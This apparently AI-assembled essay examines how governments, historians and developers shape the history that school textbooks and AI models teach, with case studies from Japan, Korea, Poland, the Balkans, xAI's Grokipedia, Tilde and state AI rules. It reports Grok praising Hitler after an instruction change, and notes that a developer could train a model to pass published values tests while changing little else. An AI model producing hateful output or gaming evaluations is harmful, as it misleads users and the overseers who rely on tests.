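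The standards take effect from 2030–31 for younger pupils and in 2033–34 for high schools, according to *SBOE gives final approval to controversial social studies standards* (Cave, 2026). Voters will have several chances to elect a different board before then. The Council on American-Islamic Relations has also said it will try to get the curriculum overturned.

### Japan's ministerial screening

In Japan, private publishers write textbooks, the education ministry screens them, and local authorities usually choose from the approved books. The historian Saburō Ienaga challenged this system in court for 32 years. The ministry rejected his high school history textbook in 1963 and later demanded changes to passages, including some on Japanese conduct in the Second World War. Ienaga sued in 1965, 1967 and 1984.

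In 1970, a Tokyo court ruled in Ienaga's favour, finding that the ministry had acted unconstitutionally by interfering with the substance of his book. Higher courts overturned that ruling, and in 1993 the Supreme Court upheld the screening system. In 1997, in Ienaga's last case, the Supreme Court upheld the system again but ruled that the ministry had acted illegally in telling him to delete a passage on Unit 731, an army unit that carried out lethal experiments on prisoners in occupied China. The ministry had argued that there was not yet enough reliable research to include it. Ienaga received 400,000 yen, a few thousand dollars, for this ruling and a lower court's rulings in his favour on other passages, including one on the Nanjing massacre.

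The Japanese judges went further into the history than the American judges did. They asked whether the ministry had made an error about the scholarship of the time that was too serious to overlook. That test leaves most decisions with the ministry but gives authors some protection against officials who ignore the research. An outside body could use the same test to review a developer's decisions, but it would need to work faster than the Japanese courts, whose Unit 731 ruling came fourteen years after the ministry's demand.

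Japan's government has also changed what its textbook screeners look for. After China and South Korea protested in 1982, it told screeners to consider relations with neighbouring countries. Rules adopted in 2014 require textbooks to reflect the government's official position where one exists. In 2021 the cabinet declared the term "military comfort women" misleading. Several publishers then removed or changed the term in books that had already passed screening, though nothing new had been discovered about the women.

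South Korea's government again objected to textbooks that Japan's education ministry approved in 2026, over Japan's claim to Dokdo and the treatment of wartime history. Koreans can only protest, because only Japanese voters can remove the government that sets the rules for these textbooks. South Korean schools teach that the islands are Korean, with the approval of a government just as answerable to its voters. Historians from the two countries have tried writing joint textbooks instead.

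Since September 2023, Russian schools have taught their oldest pupils from the only approved history textbook, which justifies the invasion of Ukraine. Vladimir Medinsky, an aide to President Putin, co-wrote it.

### Who has a vote and who doesn't

Citizens can vote out officials who misuse their power over history, but Wikipedia's readers and a chatbot's users have no equivalent. Hearings give officials information they lack, such as the mistakes Hindu groups found in California's textbooks, and create a public record of objections. Elections and hearings also make it hard for a board to pretend that nobody disagreed.

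But the people with the most at stake often have no vote. A 15-year-old Muslim told the Texas board that its standards made her feel attacked, but she was too young to vote in board elections. A minority that can vote may still lose every election. Hearings also favour whoever organises first. In California, the two Hindu foundations had their list of edits ready in September, while many of their South Asian opponents entered the dispute only after the commission had backed most of the edits.

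The largest difficulty for AI is that a board has authority only within its own jurisdiction. Texas already influences children elsewhere because publishers want to sell books in such a large state. That influence is limited because publishers can tailor books to individual states, as History News Network's *Texas Conservatives Win Curriculum Change* noted in 2010. A model's weights are harder to divide. If a developer trained its model to follow the Texas standards on early Islam, people in Indonesia and Egypt would get answers based on those standards without having had a vote for the board.

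If the developer instead gave the model a standing instruction to follow the official curriculum in each user's location, it would tell users in Seoul that Dokdo is Korean and users in Tokyo that it is Japanese. Neither group would learn much about the other side's case. Users in Turkey would be given their government's denial of the Armenian genocide. Laws on AI content have the same limit, because each government answers only to its own citizens.

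A public body has a stronger claim to decide what a chatbot teaches when it buys the chatbot for its own schools. The Texas board could reasonably decide that such a tutor should spend more time on the Alamo than on ancient China, because Texans would be paying for it and could vote the board members out. The board would still need historians to check what the tutor wrote about both subjects.

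## Scholarly authority and joint history commissions

When Robert Koons asked the Texas board for better sources on early Islam, its members could answer only by voting, whereas historians could have answered with evidence. The argument for leaving disputed history to historians is that they can read the sources, submit their claims to one another's criticism, and tell when the evidence is too limited to settle a question. A developer that accepted this argument would consult historians about a proposed dataset and follow their advice.

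### What historians know and where they go wrong

Few non-historians could check a dataset on ancient Korea. Shinohara's *Korean History Studies in Japan* reviews a year's research that depended on reading an early copy of Confucius's *Analects* on bamboo strips, notes on wood from the kingdom of Paekche, and characters on metal tableware. A legislator or an engineer who doubted one of these readings would have to ask another specialist.

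But being able to read the sources doesn't free a historian from national loyalty. Shinohara recounts that in 1910, the year Japan annexed Korea, well-known Japanese historians lent support to Japanese rule by praising legendary expeditions against ancient Korean kingdoms and linking the annexation to them. These historians were among the people in Japan best qualified to know that the expeditions were a legend.

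Specialists still divide along national lines on some questions. Pirates known as Wakō raided the coasts of Korea and China in the fourteenth century. Guex writes in *The History Textbook Controversy in Japan and South Korea* that specialists in Japan believe the pirates were partly or even mainly Koreans, while specialists in Korea hold that most came from western Japan. Both groups know the documents. A developer that consulted only one group would get a confident answer and might never learn that the other disagreed.

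Open criticism is the best protection against such errors. In an article published online in late 2020, J. Mark Ramseyer of Harvard Law School described the "comfort women" as workers who had agreed to contracts. The Harvard historians Carter Eckert and Andrew Gordon checked his citations and reported that he had not produced a single contract with a Korean woman. Harvard's Korea Institute endorsed their response in its *Statement on Academic Integrity* (2021). Anyone with a good library could repeat their check, regardless of their views on Japan. Such criticism requires open archives and scholars who can publish without fear, and many countries lack both.

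Historians are also more likely than a ministry to admit the limits of the evidence, but many disputes involve questions that evidence alone can't settle. Historians can establish who signed the treaty of annexation in 1910 and what pressure Japan put on Korea's ministers. Whether that pressure made the treaty void is a legal question, and what Japan owes Koreans today is partly a moral one. The Korean historian Lee SinCheol (2015) writes in *History Textbook Dialogue in Northeast Asia and the European Experience* that Japan treats its colonial rule as lawful, while South Korea treats it as occupation by force. Lee thinks a joint textbook is highly unlikely until the two countries settle this. Historians' opinions on the treaty are worth hearing, but a developer has no reason to prefer them to an international lawyer's.

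Someone also has to choose the historians. Japan's textbook examiners get their posts on the recommendation of earlier examiners or of the council they advise, under criteria that Guex calls vague. Poland's government could have answered Grabowski and Klein with historians from its own institute. South Korea's Northeast Asian History Foundation, a state body, promises to respond "resolutely" to distortions that infringe on the country's history and "territorial sovereignty". Japan has no reason to accept the foundation as a judge of the Dokdo dispute, even if its research is excellent.

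If historians tend to side with their own country, a developer could ask both countries to appoint historians. Governments have tried this for decades, mostly to improve school textbooks.

### Germany and Poland

The German–Polish Textbook Commission grew out of the work of Enno Meyer, a West German schoolteacher who had fought on the Eastern Front. After talking with Polish academics in exile, Meyer wrote 46 theses on how each country's textbooks should treat the other, and an institute in Braunschweig published them in 1956. According to Porta Polonica's *The German-Polish Textbook Commission*, Meyer used them to warn German authors against glorifying the Teutonic Order, the crusading knights who conquered Prussia, and to point out that Germans overlooked what their occupation had done to Poles.

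Official talks could not begin until West Germany recognised Poland's western border in December 1970. The commission first met in Warsaw in February 1972, with historians and geographers from both countries. Its task was to review textbooks and recommend changes, which neither government had to adopt.

In 1976 the commission published 26 agreed recommendations. They left out two of the most important events in modern Polish history: the secret protocol of 1939, in which Hitler and Stalin divided Poland, and the Soviet shootings at Katyn. The Polish members lived under a communist government that forbade people to tell the truth about either. After 1989 the members could discuss both freely, and the commission turned to producing teaching materials.

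The joint German-Polish textbook *Europe – Our History* began with a proposal by Germany's foreign minister in 2006. Before writing began, a study compared the two countries' curricula and found that they overlapped substantially, according to the textbook's website. Four volumes appeared between 2016 and 2020. They present a single text, followed by sources from several viewpoints, and explain why the same event can matter far more in one country than in the other.

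A foreign minister from Poland's nationalist Law and Justice party helped present the first volume, but his government objected to the last, which covers the Second World War and after. DW's *German-Polish history textbook finally approved in Poland* (2024) lists the complaints: too little on the Catholic Church, too much on the Berlin Wall compared with the Polish trade union Solidarity, and too harsh a judgement of the 1944 Warsaw Uprising. All three are about emphasis or judgement, and an elected government has some claim to be heard on both. The publisher withdrew the volume before the ministry could formally reject it, and a new government approved the series in July 2024.

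Few Polish teachers used the earlier volumes while the last one lacked approval. Publishers had sold about 30,000 copies by the end of 2023, and Bavaria's schools do not use the series because it has too little on their region. In *The success of 'Europa'*, the commission's chairs, Julkowska and Bömelburg, reply that sales are a very limited measure and that other publishers are adding more Polish history to their books. The chairs are judging their own project, but anyone could test their claim about other publishers by comparing old and new editions of those books.

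The commission has lasted more than fifty years partly because the border dispute had ended before the commission started and neither country stood to lose much if a meeting failed.

### France and Germany

The Franco-German textbook had an easier start. In 2003 about 500 young people at a Franco-German youth parliament in Berlin asked for a common history book, and both governments agreed, according to *The Franco-German Joint History Textbook* (2025). A team of historians from the two countries produced the first volume, on the period since 1945, in 2006, and two more followed by 2011. The French and German editions have the same content and are meant for the last years of secondary school, but teachers have used them mainly in bilingual classes.

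By 2003 France and Germany had been close partners for forty years, so their historians had few national disputes left to settle and less reason to notice the assumptions they shared. Lee criticises the book's treatment of colonialism, quoting a passage that describes how Europe "spread out across the whole world" but refers to "American imperialist influence" in Latin America. The criticism is partly unfair, because the same passage states that European powers conquered Africa and mentions colonial rule and informal imperialism. But Lee is right that a former colony might have told the story differently. Algerians were not represented on the team, although France ruled Algeria for 132 years. When two parties agree on an account, a developer should check whether it also concerns a third party.

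### Japan and South Korea

In October 2001, after a nationalist Japanese textbook had caused a diplomatic row, the leaders of Japan and South Korea agreed on joint historical research. A committee of historians from both countries worked in two rounds between May 2002 and March 2010, while their governments were still arguing.

The first report, in June 2005, ran to 1,900 pages. It gave each side's views separately because members considered a collective view "impossible", according to The Japan Times' *Gaps dog history study with South Korea* (2005). In the second round, 17 scholars from each country worked in four groups, one of them on textbooks, and produced another 2,200 pages.

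The historians' main agreement was to abandon the theory that Japan had once ruled Gaya, a group of small states in ancient southern Korea (Jung, 2010, *Japan Retracts Claims on Occupation of Ancient Korean Kingdoms*). Japan had used the theory to justify annexing Korea, and some conservative textbooks still included it. Many specialists in Japan had given it up long before, so the committee mostly recorded a change of opinion rather than causing one. Even so, a rejection by Japanese scholars appointed under an official agreement is better evidence against the theory than a rejection by Koreans alone, because the theory flattered Japan.

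Lee notes that in a parallel project between Japan and China, the Japanese participants similarly acknowledged that their country's army had committed a massacre at Nanjing, though the two sides could not agree on the number of victims. Developers could look for such concessions in the reports of any joint commission and give them extra weight.

The Japanese and Korean historians reached no agreement on the annexation, forced labour or the "comfort women". The textbook group's meetings often broke down. Its Korean members complained that Japanese textbooks had given the women less and less space since 1996. A Japanese member complained that no South Korean textbook mentioned the apologies and expressions of remorse by Japan's emperors and prime ministers, according to The Japan Times' *Japan, S. Korea researchers at odds over forced labor, 'comfort women'*. Another wrote afterwards that the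 group had "achieved nothing". Anyone can easily check the two complaints about textbooks by counting the pages or looking for the apologies.

Neither Japan nor South Korea had promised to use the results in its schools, and after the first round Japan refused a South Korean request to do so. As of 2023, there had been no third round.

Reviewers disagree about the committee's value. Lee found little in the reports except each side's assertions. Shinohara read the papers on ancient history, which Japanese and Korean scholars had written in pairs, and praised the contact between the scholars. For someone building a dataset, a pair of signed papers with footnotes can be more useful than a vague compromise, because the footnotes show which documents each side relies on.

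A joint commission's failure to agree on a claim doesn't make the claim contested. If a developer treated every point without a joint statement as open, any government could reopen a settled question, such as whether the Japanese military's brothels existed, by appointing a scholar who refuses to sign.

Official teams may also make a disagreement look wider than it is. Guex found that 25 of the 35 complaints South Korea made about Japanese textbooks in 2001 concerned one book that very few schools adopted. The most widely used Japanese textbooks plainly described the annexation of Korea as forced.

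Scholars and teachers who chose their own partners had more success. In 2005, after three years of work, 54 authors from China, Japan and South Korea published a supplementary textbook on modern history. Lee, who took part in the forum that led to the book, reports that they agreed easily on its composition. But they had come together to oppose the nationalist textbook, so their agreement is weak evidence of what that textbook's supporters might accept.

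### Bulgaria and North Macedonia

Many Bulgarians regard Macedonian identity as an invention of communist Yugoslavia, while Macedonians insist they are a distinct people. In 2017 the two countries signed a friendship treaty that provided for a joint commission on history and education. The commission started work in 2018 under the two foreign ministries, although its members are supposed to act independently, according to the Georg Eckert Institute's *The Joint Bulgaria-North Macedonia's Commission*. Its job was to propose changes to textbooks and find people and events that both countries could commemorate.

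The Bulgaria–North Macedonia joint history commission at first recommended joint celebrations of five medieval figures, including Saints Cyril and Methodius, and agreed on recommendations about ancient history. Its members later failed to agree on the legacy of the Archbishopric of Ohrid, a church founded in the eleventh century. In November 2025 the Bulgarian co-chair, Angel Dimitrov, said that after 38 meetings they were still on the seventh-grade textbook. He answered "to nowhere" when asked how far they had got, in BNT's *Professor Angel Dimitrov on the Bulgaria–North Macedonia Joint Commission on Historical Issues*.

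The Bulgarian and Macedonian members of the joint history commission blame each other for the lack of progress. In June 2026 the Bulgarian members said their colleagues had refused to adopt a text on Ohrid that both sides had accepted in principle two years earlier, according to BTA's *Latest Joint Historical Commission Meeting between Bulgaria and North Macedonia Ends without Progress*. After the 45th session, on 3 and 4 December, the Macedonian members said they had exhausted the possibilities for agreement on Ohrid for now. They also complained that the Bulgarians had turned down two joint commemorations, one of early resistance to Nazism and persecution in 1941 and one of the end of the Second World War, according to Marija's *Bulgaria did not agree to a joint honoring of the anti-fascist fight* (2026).

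The proposal about 1941 was less neutral than it sounds. Bulgaria, then allied with Germany, took over most of what is now North Macedonia that year and later helped send the local Jews to their deaths. Bulgaria's government objects to calling the takeover an occupation.

The members have worked under heavy political pressure. In September 2019 Bulgaria's president told the Bulgarian team that the commission was lagging far behind North Macedonia's progress towards the European Union. Since 2022 an agreement has tied North Macedonia's progress in membership talks, which have yet to open, to the commission's work. *Waiting for Godot* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, reports that the government elected in North Macedonia in 2024 replaced the country's commission members and accused the old ones of failing to defend the national interest. Macedonian historians can therefore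 lose their posts for conceding a point about a medieval church, and Bulgarian historians can help keep North Macedonia out of the EU by refusing to compromise.

Lee credits much of the success of Europe's textbook projects to the shared goal of European integration. Bulgaria and North Macedonia officially share that goal, but only Bulgaria is an EU member, so it can make demands. OSW mentions proposals to put the commission under UNESCO or to learn from the German–Polish model, but neither government has taken them up.

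A developer can't withhold anything as valuable as EU membership, but it could create a similar deadlock by promising to train only on what both teams sign. The side that preferred the model's current answers could then keep them by refusing to sign.

### Two accounts on one page

A group of Israeli and Palestinian teachers avoided this deadlock by not seeking a common account. In 2002 the Palestinian education researcher Sami Adwan and the Israeli psychologist Dan Bar-On brought them together to write two histories of the conflict, one by the Israeli teachers and one by the Palestinian teachers. Each group commented on the other's drafts. The two accounts appear in parallel columns, with space between them for pupils to write their own responses. In the chapter on 1948, one column describes Israel's War of Independence and the other the Nakba, or catastrophe.

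Some teachers tried the booklets in class, but neither side's education authorities adopted them for general use. In 2010 Israel's education ministry ordered a high school near Gaza to stop teaching from them. An English edition, *Side by Side*, appeared in 2012.

Parallel accounts are informative when people disagree about what an event meant. No document can settle whether 1948 was a deliverance or a catastrophe, but an Israeli pupil who reads the Palestinian account learns how Palestinians understand their own past. An outsider's summary would probably lose much of that.

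The format works badly when the columns disagree about facts. According to many older Israeli accounts, Palestinians fled because Arab leaders told them to. In the late 1980s the Israeli historian Benny Morris used newly opened archives to show that such orders explained little of the flight and that Israeli forces had expelled many people. Printing the older claim opposite the Palestinian account would give pupils two stories and no way to choose between them. It would also hide that an Israeli did much to correct the Israeli version.

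For an event that some people deny, such as the Armenian genocide, parallel columns would create false balance. A better layout would put the established facts in a single text at the top and use columns only for what people still dispute or understand differently. A chatbot's answer could follow the same order. Developers would again need historians to decide what belongs at the top.

### The *Hwandan Gogi* affair

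Historians can do this work only if politicians let them. On 12 December 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, attended a briefing by the Northeast Asian History Foundation and raised the *Hwandan Gogi*, a book that describes a Korean empire ruling all of Eurasia for more than 3,000 years. The foundation's chair, Park Ji-hyang, replied that the foundation gave priority to documentary evidence. Moon (2025) reports in *South Korean President Lee Jae Myung's reference to disputed history book draws scrutiny* that the president then asked whether the *Hwandan Gogi* was not also a historical text.

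The book supposedly dates from 1911 and draws on much older works, but the founder of a religious movement first published it in 1979. Nobody has produced a verifiable manuscript from before the twentieth century. The text contains modern vocabulary and passages that match modern works word for word. Ki Kyoung-ryang, a historian at the Catholic University of Korea, told Moon that among historians there was "not 1 percent of room for debate".

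Two days after the briefing, the president's spokesperson said the remarks were not an endorsement. On 17 December, 48 academic associations called the book a fabrication and asked the government not to support such "pseudo-history", according to The Asia Business Daily's *48 Academic Associations Issue Statement on "Hwandangogi" Remarks*. They also denied that historians and the book's followers were having an academic debate.

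The president gave no order, and the foundation did not change its position. But the question came from the head of the government that oversees the foundation, and it suggested that a forgery was one source among others. A chair who wanted to please the president could have announced a study of "both views". The associations could object more freely because they did not belong to the foundation. A developer that relied on a single state institute would not have had the protection of independent associations.

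A developer also should not simply count signatures. The Asia Business Daily's *Historians Also Urge Withdrawal of Independence Hall Director Appointment* reports that in August 2024, 48 historical organisations urged the government to withdraw its choice of director for the Independence Hall, a national museum, because they objected to his views on history. Who should run a museum is partly a political question, and historians' training gives them less authority on it than on the age of a manuscript.

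The Korea Herald illustrated Moon's article with a Google Gemini-generated map of the imaginary empire. The caption makes clear that the map is AI-generated and shows only what the book claims, but a developer that collected the picture without the caption would add more false evidence to its training data.

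## What developers and governments decide now

Korean historians can call the *Hwandan Gogi* a fabrication, but only developers can keep its imaginary empire out of a training corpus. Developers mostly follow their own rules, although several governments now tell them what standards a model's answers or training data should meet.

### The published rules of four developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each published rules on disputed questions. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* highlighted a section of an earlier version headed "Assume an objective point of view". Under this section, the model should describe significant views fairly and give each one attention according to how widely people accept it and how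 much evidence supports it. This resembles Wikipedia's due weight rule, except that Wikipedia looks for support only in reliable sources. "Acceptance" could also mean acceptance by a public whose government controls its schools and newspapers.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists objectivity as a "user level" rule, so users can set it aside. A user who asks for a partisan speech about Popov, for example, can get one.

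Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should give balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly, even if some people object, and avoid false balance. This is close to Michael Hand's epistemic criterion. In its shorter overview of the Gemini app, Google says the model should offer several viewpoints on subjects that primary sources and expert consensus can't settle.

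xAI's rules appear in the standing instructions it publishes for Grok. In July 2025 these told Grok to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. Another line told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X, and xAI removed that line the same day. The instruction about the media has a weakness of its own, because it tells the model to distrust newspapers without telling it to be equally wary of anonymous posts.

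A model that followed OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's rules would probably state that the Ottoman government deported its Armenians and that mass killing followed. The rules give less guidance on whether to use the word "genocide". They don't specify who decides when a question is settled or which historians' consensus counts. In practice, the developer's staff and raters decide, and readers see only the resulting answers.

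Those answers may not follow the rules anyway. OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models complied much better than its best system of the previous May, but still had "significant room for growth".

### Asking a developer for a correction

None of these four developers has announced a public procedure through which people can propose corrections to its training data on history, receive a reasoned reply and appeal the decision. Users can mark an answer as bad. OpenAI took account of comments on the first Model Spec when revising it and has surveyed the public about its rules, but a general rule about objectivity doesn't settle a specific dispute such as who invented radio.

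Developers have been more likely to consider a large dataset from an organisation than a single correction from a reader. In November 2023 OpenAI invited organisations to offer it datasets, and mentioned that it had worked with Iceland's government and an Icelandic company, Miðeind, to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. Such a partnership lets an organisation contribute training data, but nobody has to tell the people who dispute its account. If Japan's foreign ministry offered an archive on Takeshima, Koreans might learn of it only from the model's answers.

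People in the European Union have a legal right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block answers about the person. Even a plain error about a living person with a legal right to correction was therefore hard to fix in a model's weights. The right doesn't extend to dead people such as King Sejong.

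xAI comes closest to a public channel, through Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. Readers can suggest corrections to an article, and Grok accepts or rejects them. This means that the model that wrote the disputed sentence also judges the objection to it.

### Grok and the corpus of human knowledge

Before Grokipedia, Elon Musk, who controls xAI, announced a more ambitious plan. He wrote on X on 21 June 2025 that a coming version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected data contain too much "garbage".

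Training corpora do contain errors and propaganda, so the complaint has some basis. But the filters that developers already use remove some documents and leave the rest as their authors wrote them, whereas a rewritten corpus would replace the originals with Grok's version. If Grok wrongly "corrected" a Polish memoir about Katyn, the next model would be trained on the correction without the original, and researchers could no longer trace the claim to the memoir.

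Musk also asked X users for statements that were politically incorrect but true, to help train Grok. Digital Watch's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to replace historical facts* reports that the replies included Holocaust distortion and pseudoscientific racism. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called the plan "straight out of 1984". xAI could have discarded all the replies, so they don't show what it trained on, but they do show what an open call attracts when it has no rules on sources.

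xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without publishing a rewritten corpus, so outsiders could not tell how much of the plan it had carried out. Grokipedia opened on 27 October with about 885,000 articles. Many were close copies of Wikipedia's, as Wikipedia's licence allows if the copier gives credit. Others were new.

Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia in a November 2025 study, *What did Elon change?* Grokipedia's articles differed most from Wikipedia's on politicians and controversial subjects, and they far more often cited sources that Wikipedia's editors reject. The researchers counted 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. An article about neo-Nazis might reasonably quote the forum without endorsing it, but Wikipedia's editors would normally ask for a scholar's account instead. A separate comparison led by Taha Yasseri of Trinity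 College Dublin found that Grokipedia's articles were longer than Wikipedia's and had fewer references per word.

Neither study checked the history line by line, as a specialist would. The British historian Richard Evans did so for a few entries and told The Guardian that November that he had found false statements in the one about himself. The article on Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, repeated untruths that Speer had spread about his own past, although a German biography had corrected them in 2017. Speer's memoirs sold extremely well, and much popular writing follows them. A model that learns from the bulk of the text will tend to learn Speer's version, and using the same model to delete errors from the corpus won't help if it can't identify these.

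A few examples from one historian can't give an error rate for the whole encyclopedia, and xAI can revise its articles quickly. But by January 2026, Grokipedia's articles were already reaching users of a competitor's product. When The Guardian asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, the model cited Grokipedia nine times, including in answers about Evans, who had been an expert witness against the Holocaust denier David Irving. The model did not cite Grokipedia on subjects where the press had already exposed the encyclopedia's errors. OpenAI replied that its search draws on a broad range of public sources and applies safety filters.

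### TildeOpen and the Russian web

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, removed text instead of rewriting it when preparing the training data for TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM* how the company filtered the Russian part of the data, and say they know of no earlier model whose developers had done the same.

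They first blocked web addresses, including those of the Pravda network and of Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining documents. They then had a program sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by which words tended to occur together, and deleted every document in clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents and left more than 70 billion tokens.

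They have a good reason. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison, so the Russian web contains far less of that opposition than Russians would otherwise publish. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that the remaining text reflects legal suppression rather than real agreement among Russians, and that a model trained on it would learn only one side. Waight and colleagues' work on Chinese state media supports this concern.

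The method was much cruder than the reasoning, because a cluster groups documents by subject rather than by the position they take. An essay on Katyn by Memorial, the Russian human rights group that documented Soviet crimes until a court ordered its closure, would use many of the same words as an article denying Soviet guilt, so a filter like this could delete both. It could also delete the work of Russian historians in exile, who have written a great deal that the censors could not stop and that a developer would particularly want to keep.

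Tilde applied the topic filter only to Russian. The paper justifies this by describing the other languages' media as places where people can and do express a range of views. But the 34 languages include Turkish, and prosecutors in Turkey have charged writers who called the events of 1915 genocide with insulting the nation. If censorship is a reason to remove Russian text on history, it is also a reason to closely examine Turkish text about the Armenians.

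#### What the law required

According to the paper, compliance with restrictions on sanctioned sites is "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice". The EU has banned broadcasting and distributing the content of several Russian state outlets since March 2022, and its General Court upheld the ban in July 2022. Collecting old pages to train a model less clearly counts as distribution, but a cautious company could reasonably exclude them anyway.

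The obligation covers only particular outlets. No EU law required Tilde to delete a private Russian website's article on the Second World War because it fell into a cluster about history, so the topic filter was an editorial choice. Tilde is also based in Latvia, which is a party to one of the disputes. Moscow maintains that Latvia joined the Soviet Union lawfully in 1940, whereas Latvia and most historians describe an occupation. Tilde may well be right about the occupation, but a Russian reader would have grounds to ask for a decision from someone outside Latvia.

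Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering may have reduced the model's knowledge of Russian society and culture. They report that they did no formal safety or bias evaluation because most of the model's languages lack suitable tests, and that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They could not afford to train a second model without the filter for comparison, so nobody knows whether deleting those documents made the model's answers about history more accurate or only less informative.

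### The American order on "historical accuracy"

Governments can influence these decisions as customers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first requires a model to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires a model to be neutral and nonpartisan, and bars its developer from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

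The order cites a real failure by Google's Gemini. In February 2024, the model generated images of popes, Vikings and America's founders with the wrong race or sex, and of German soldiers from 1943 as Black and Asian. Google apologised and suspended the model's ability to generate images of people. The images were plainly wrong because Google had adjusted the model to show a variety of people without accounting for historical subjects.

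Few historians would object to the first principle as written, but the order doesn't define historical accuracy or appoint anyone to judge it, and the government that signed it has strong views about history. In an order four months earlier, that government accused earlier officials of rewriting American history and told the Smithsonian's museums and the national parks to change how they present it. In January 2026 the National Park Service took down panels in Philadelphia about the people George Washington enslaved there, although nobody had shown that the panels were false. If an agency applied the same standard of accuracy to a model, the developer would have to leave out true statements to keep the contract.

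The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance is milder than the order's title suggests. It mainly tells agencies to ask suppliers for documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and for a way for users to report answers that break the principles. A developer can meet much of the second principle by disclosing its instructions to the model. It does not have to hand over the model's weights or submit its training data for approval. If the developer breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can cancel and charge it for removing the system.

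The reporting channel is closer to a public procedure for corrections than anything the developers offer, but it serves government users. A descendant of someone Washington enslaved would have no right to use it. The order also doesn't directly affect what a company sells to customers outside the government. It could still affect those sales indirectly, since a developer that changes a model's weights for one big customer may find it cheaper to sell everyone the same model.

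### China's checks on the corpus

China regulates training data through its interim measures on generative AI, which have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or split the country. They must also get training data from lawful sources and improve its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

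A technical document from February 2024 set numerical thresholds for these duties, and a national standard has since incorporated much of it. Developers must sample each source before collecting text from it, and may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful. They must then have people check at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the whole corpus, and at least 96 per cent of those items must pass. The list of unacceptable content begins with subverting state power and includes damaging the national image.

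The document also limits how often a model may refuse to answer. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, and heroes and martyrs, among other subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them. A developer therefore can't comply by having its model decline every question about the Communist Party's past, so the model needs acceptable answers. Chinese law narrows the range of acceptable answers, because since 2021 anyone who insults or slanders heroes and martyrs has risked up to three years in prison.

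Developers elsewhere might envy parts of the Chinese procedure. The thresholds are public, they apply before training, and someone has to read a sample of the data. Developers could use a similar check to test whether a historical dataset's citations support its claims. But a Chinese reviewer who passed an accurate document on the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would be failing at the job. A 96 per cent pass rate measures how well the corpus fits the state's rules, and a corpus that was entirely wrong about 1989 would score just as high.

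### Russia's values test

Russia's parliament passed an AI law in July 2026, and Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported the president's signature on 27 July. The law creates two privileged kinds of large model. A "sovereign" model must come entirely from a Russian developer, while a "national" one may use foreign components with an open licence. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that both must have a Russian-controlled owner, keep their data in Russia, and obtain confirmation that they comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

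These values bear on history, because the presidential decree that defines them lists patriotism, service to the fatherland and "historical memory". Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reports that Russian companies criticised the first draft of the bill, but that the principle of respecting traditional values survived.

The law restricts training data less than the original bill, which would have required sovereign and national models to train only on Russian data. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the June revision dropped this requirement. The remaining data provisions mostly help developers get more text. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) mentions access to state data for training, and Pepeliaev Group describes a copyright exception for works that are freely accessible or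 that the developer obtained lawfully. Russian officials do not have to approve each document in a training corpus.

The state will check the answers instead. In November the digital ministry published the detailed rules for public comment, according to CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026). Under a draft that the independent channel TV Rain found, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would examine the models at the state's expense. Developers would disclose a model's architecture and size and give the institute unlimited access to it, according to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). The institute would then ask the model test questions and compare its replies with reference data, partly using other AI models. The rules would take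 effect on 1 March 2027.

Under this draft, whoever writes the reference data decides what counts as a correct account of the past. The institute's specialists know software, not the diplomacy of 1939, so they would depend on other parts of the state for answers. The test questions would be published at most once a year. Publication would let outsiders see which subjects the government cares about, but it would also let a developer train a model to pass those questions and change little else.

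President Putin has defended this kind of control by arguing that a model trained on foreign values subtly passes those values on to its users. He is partly right, since Waight and colleagues found a similar effect from text produced in states that control their press. That is a reason to let readers see where a model's accounts come from, but a poor reason to replace several foreign influences with a single domestic one.

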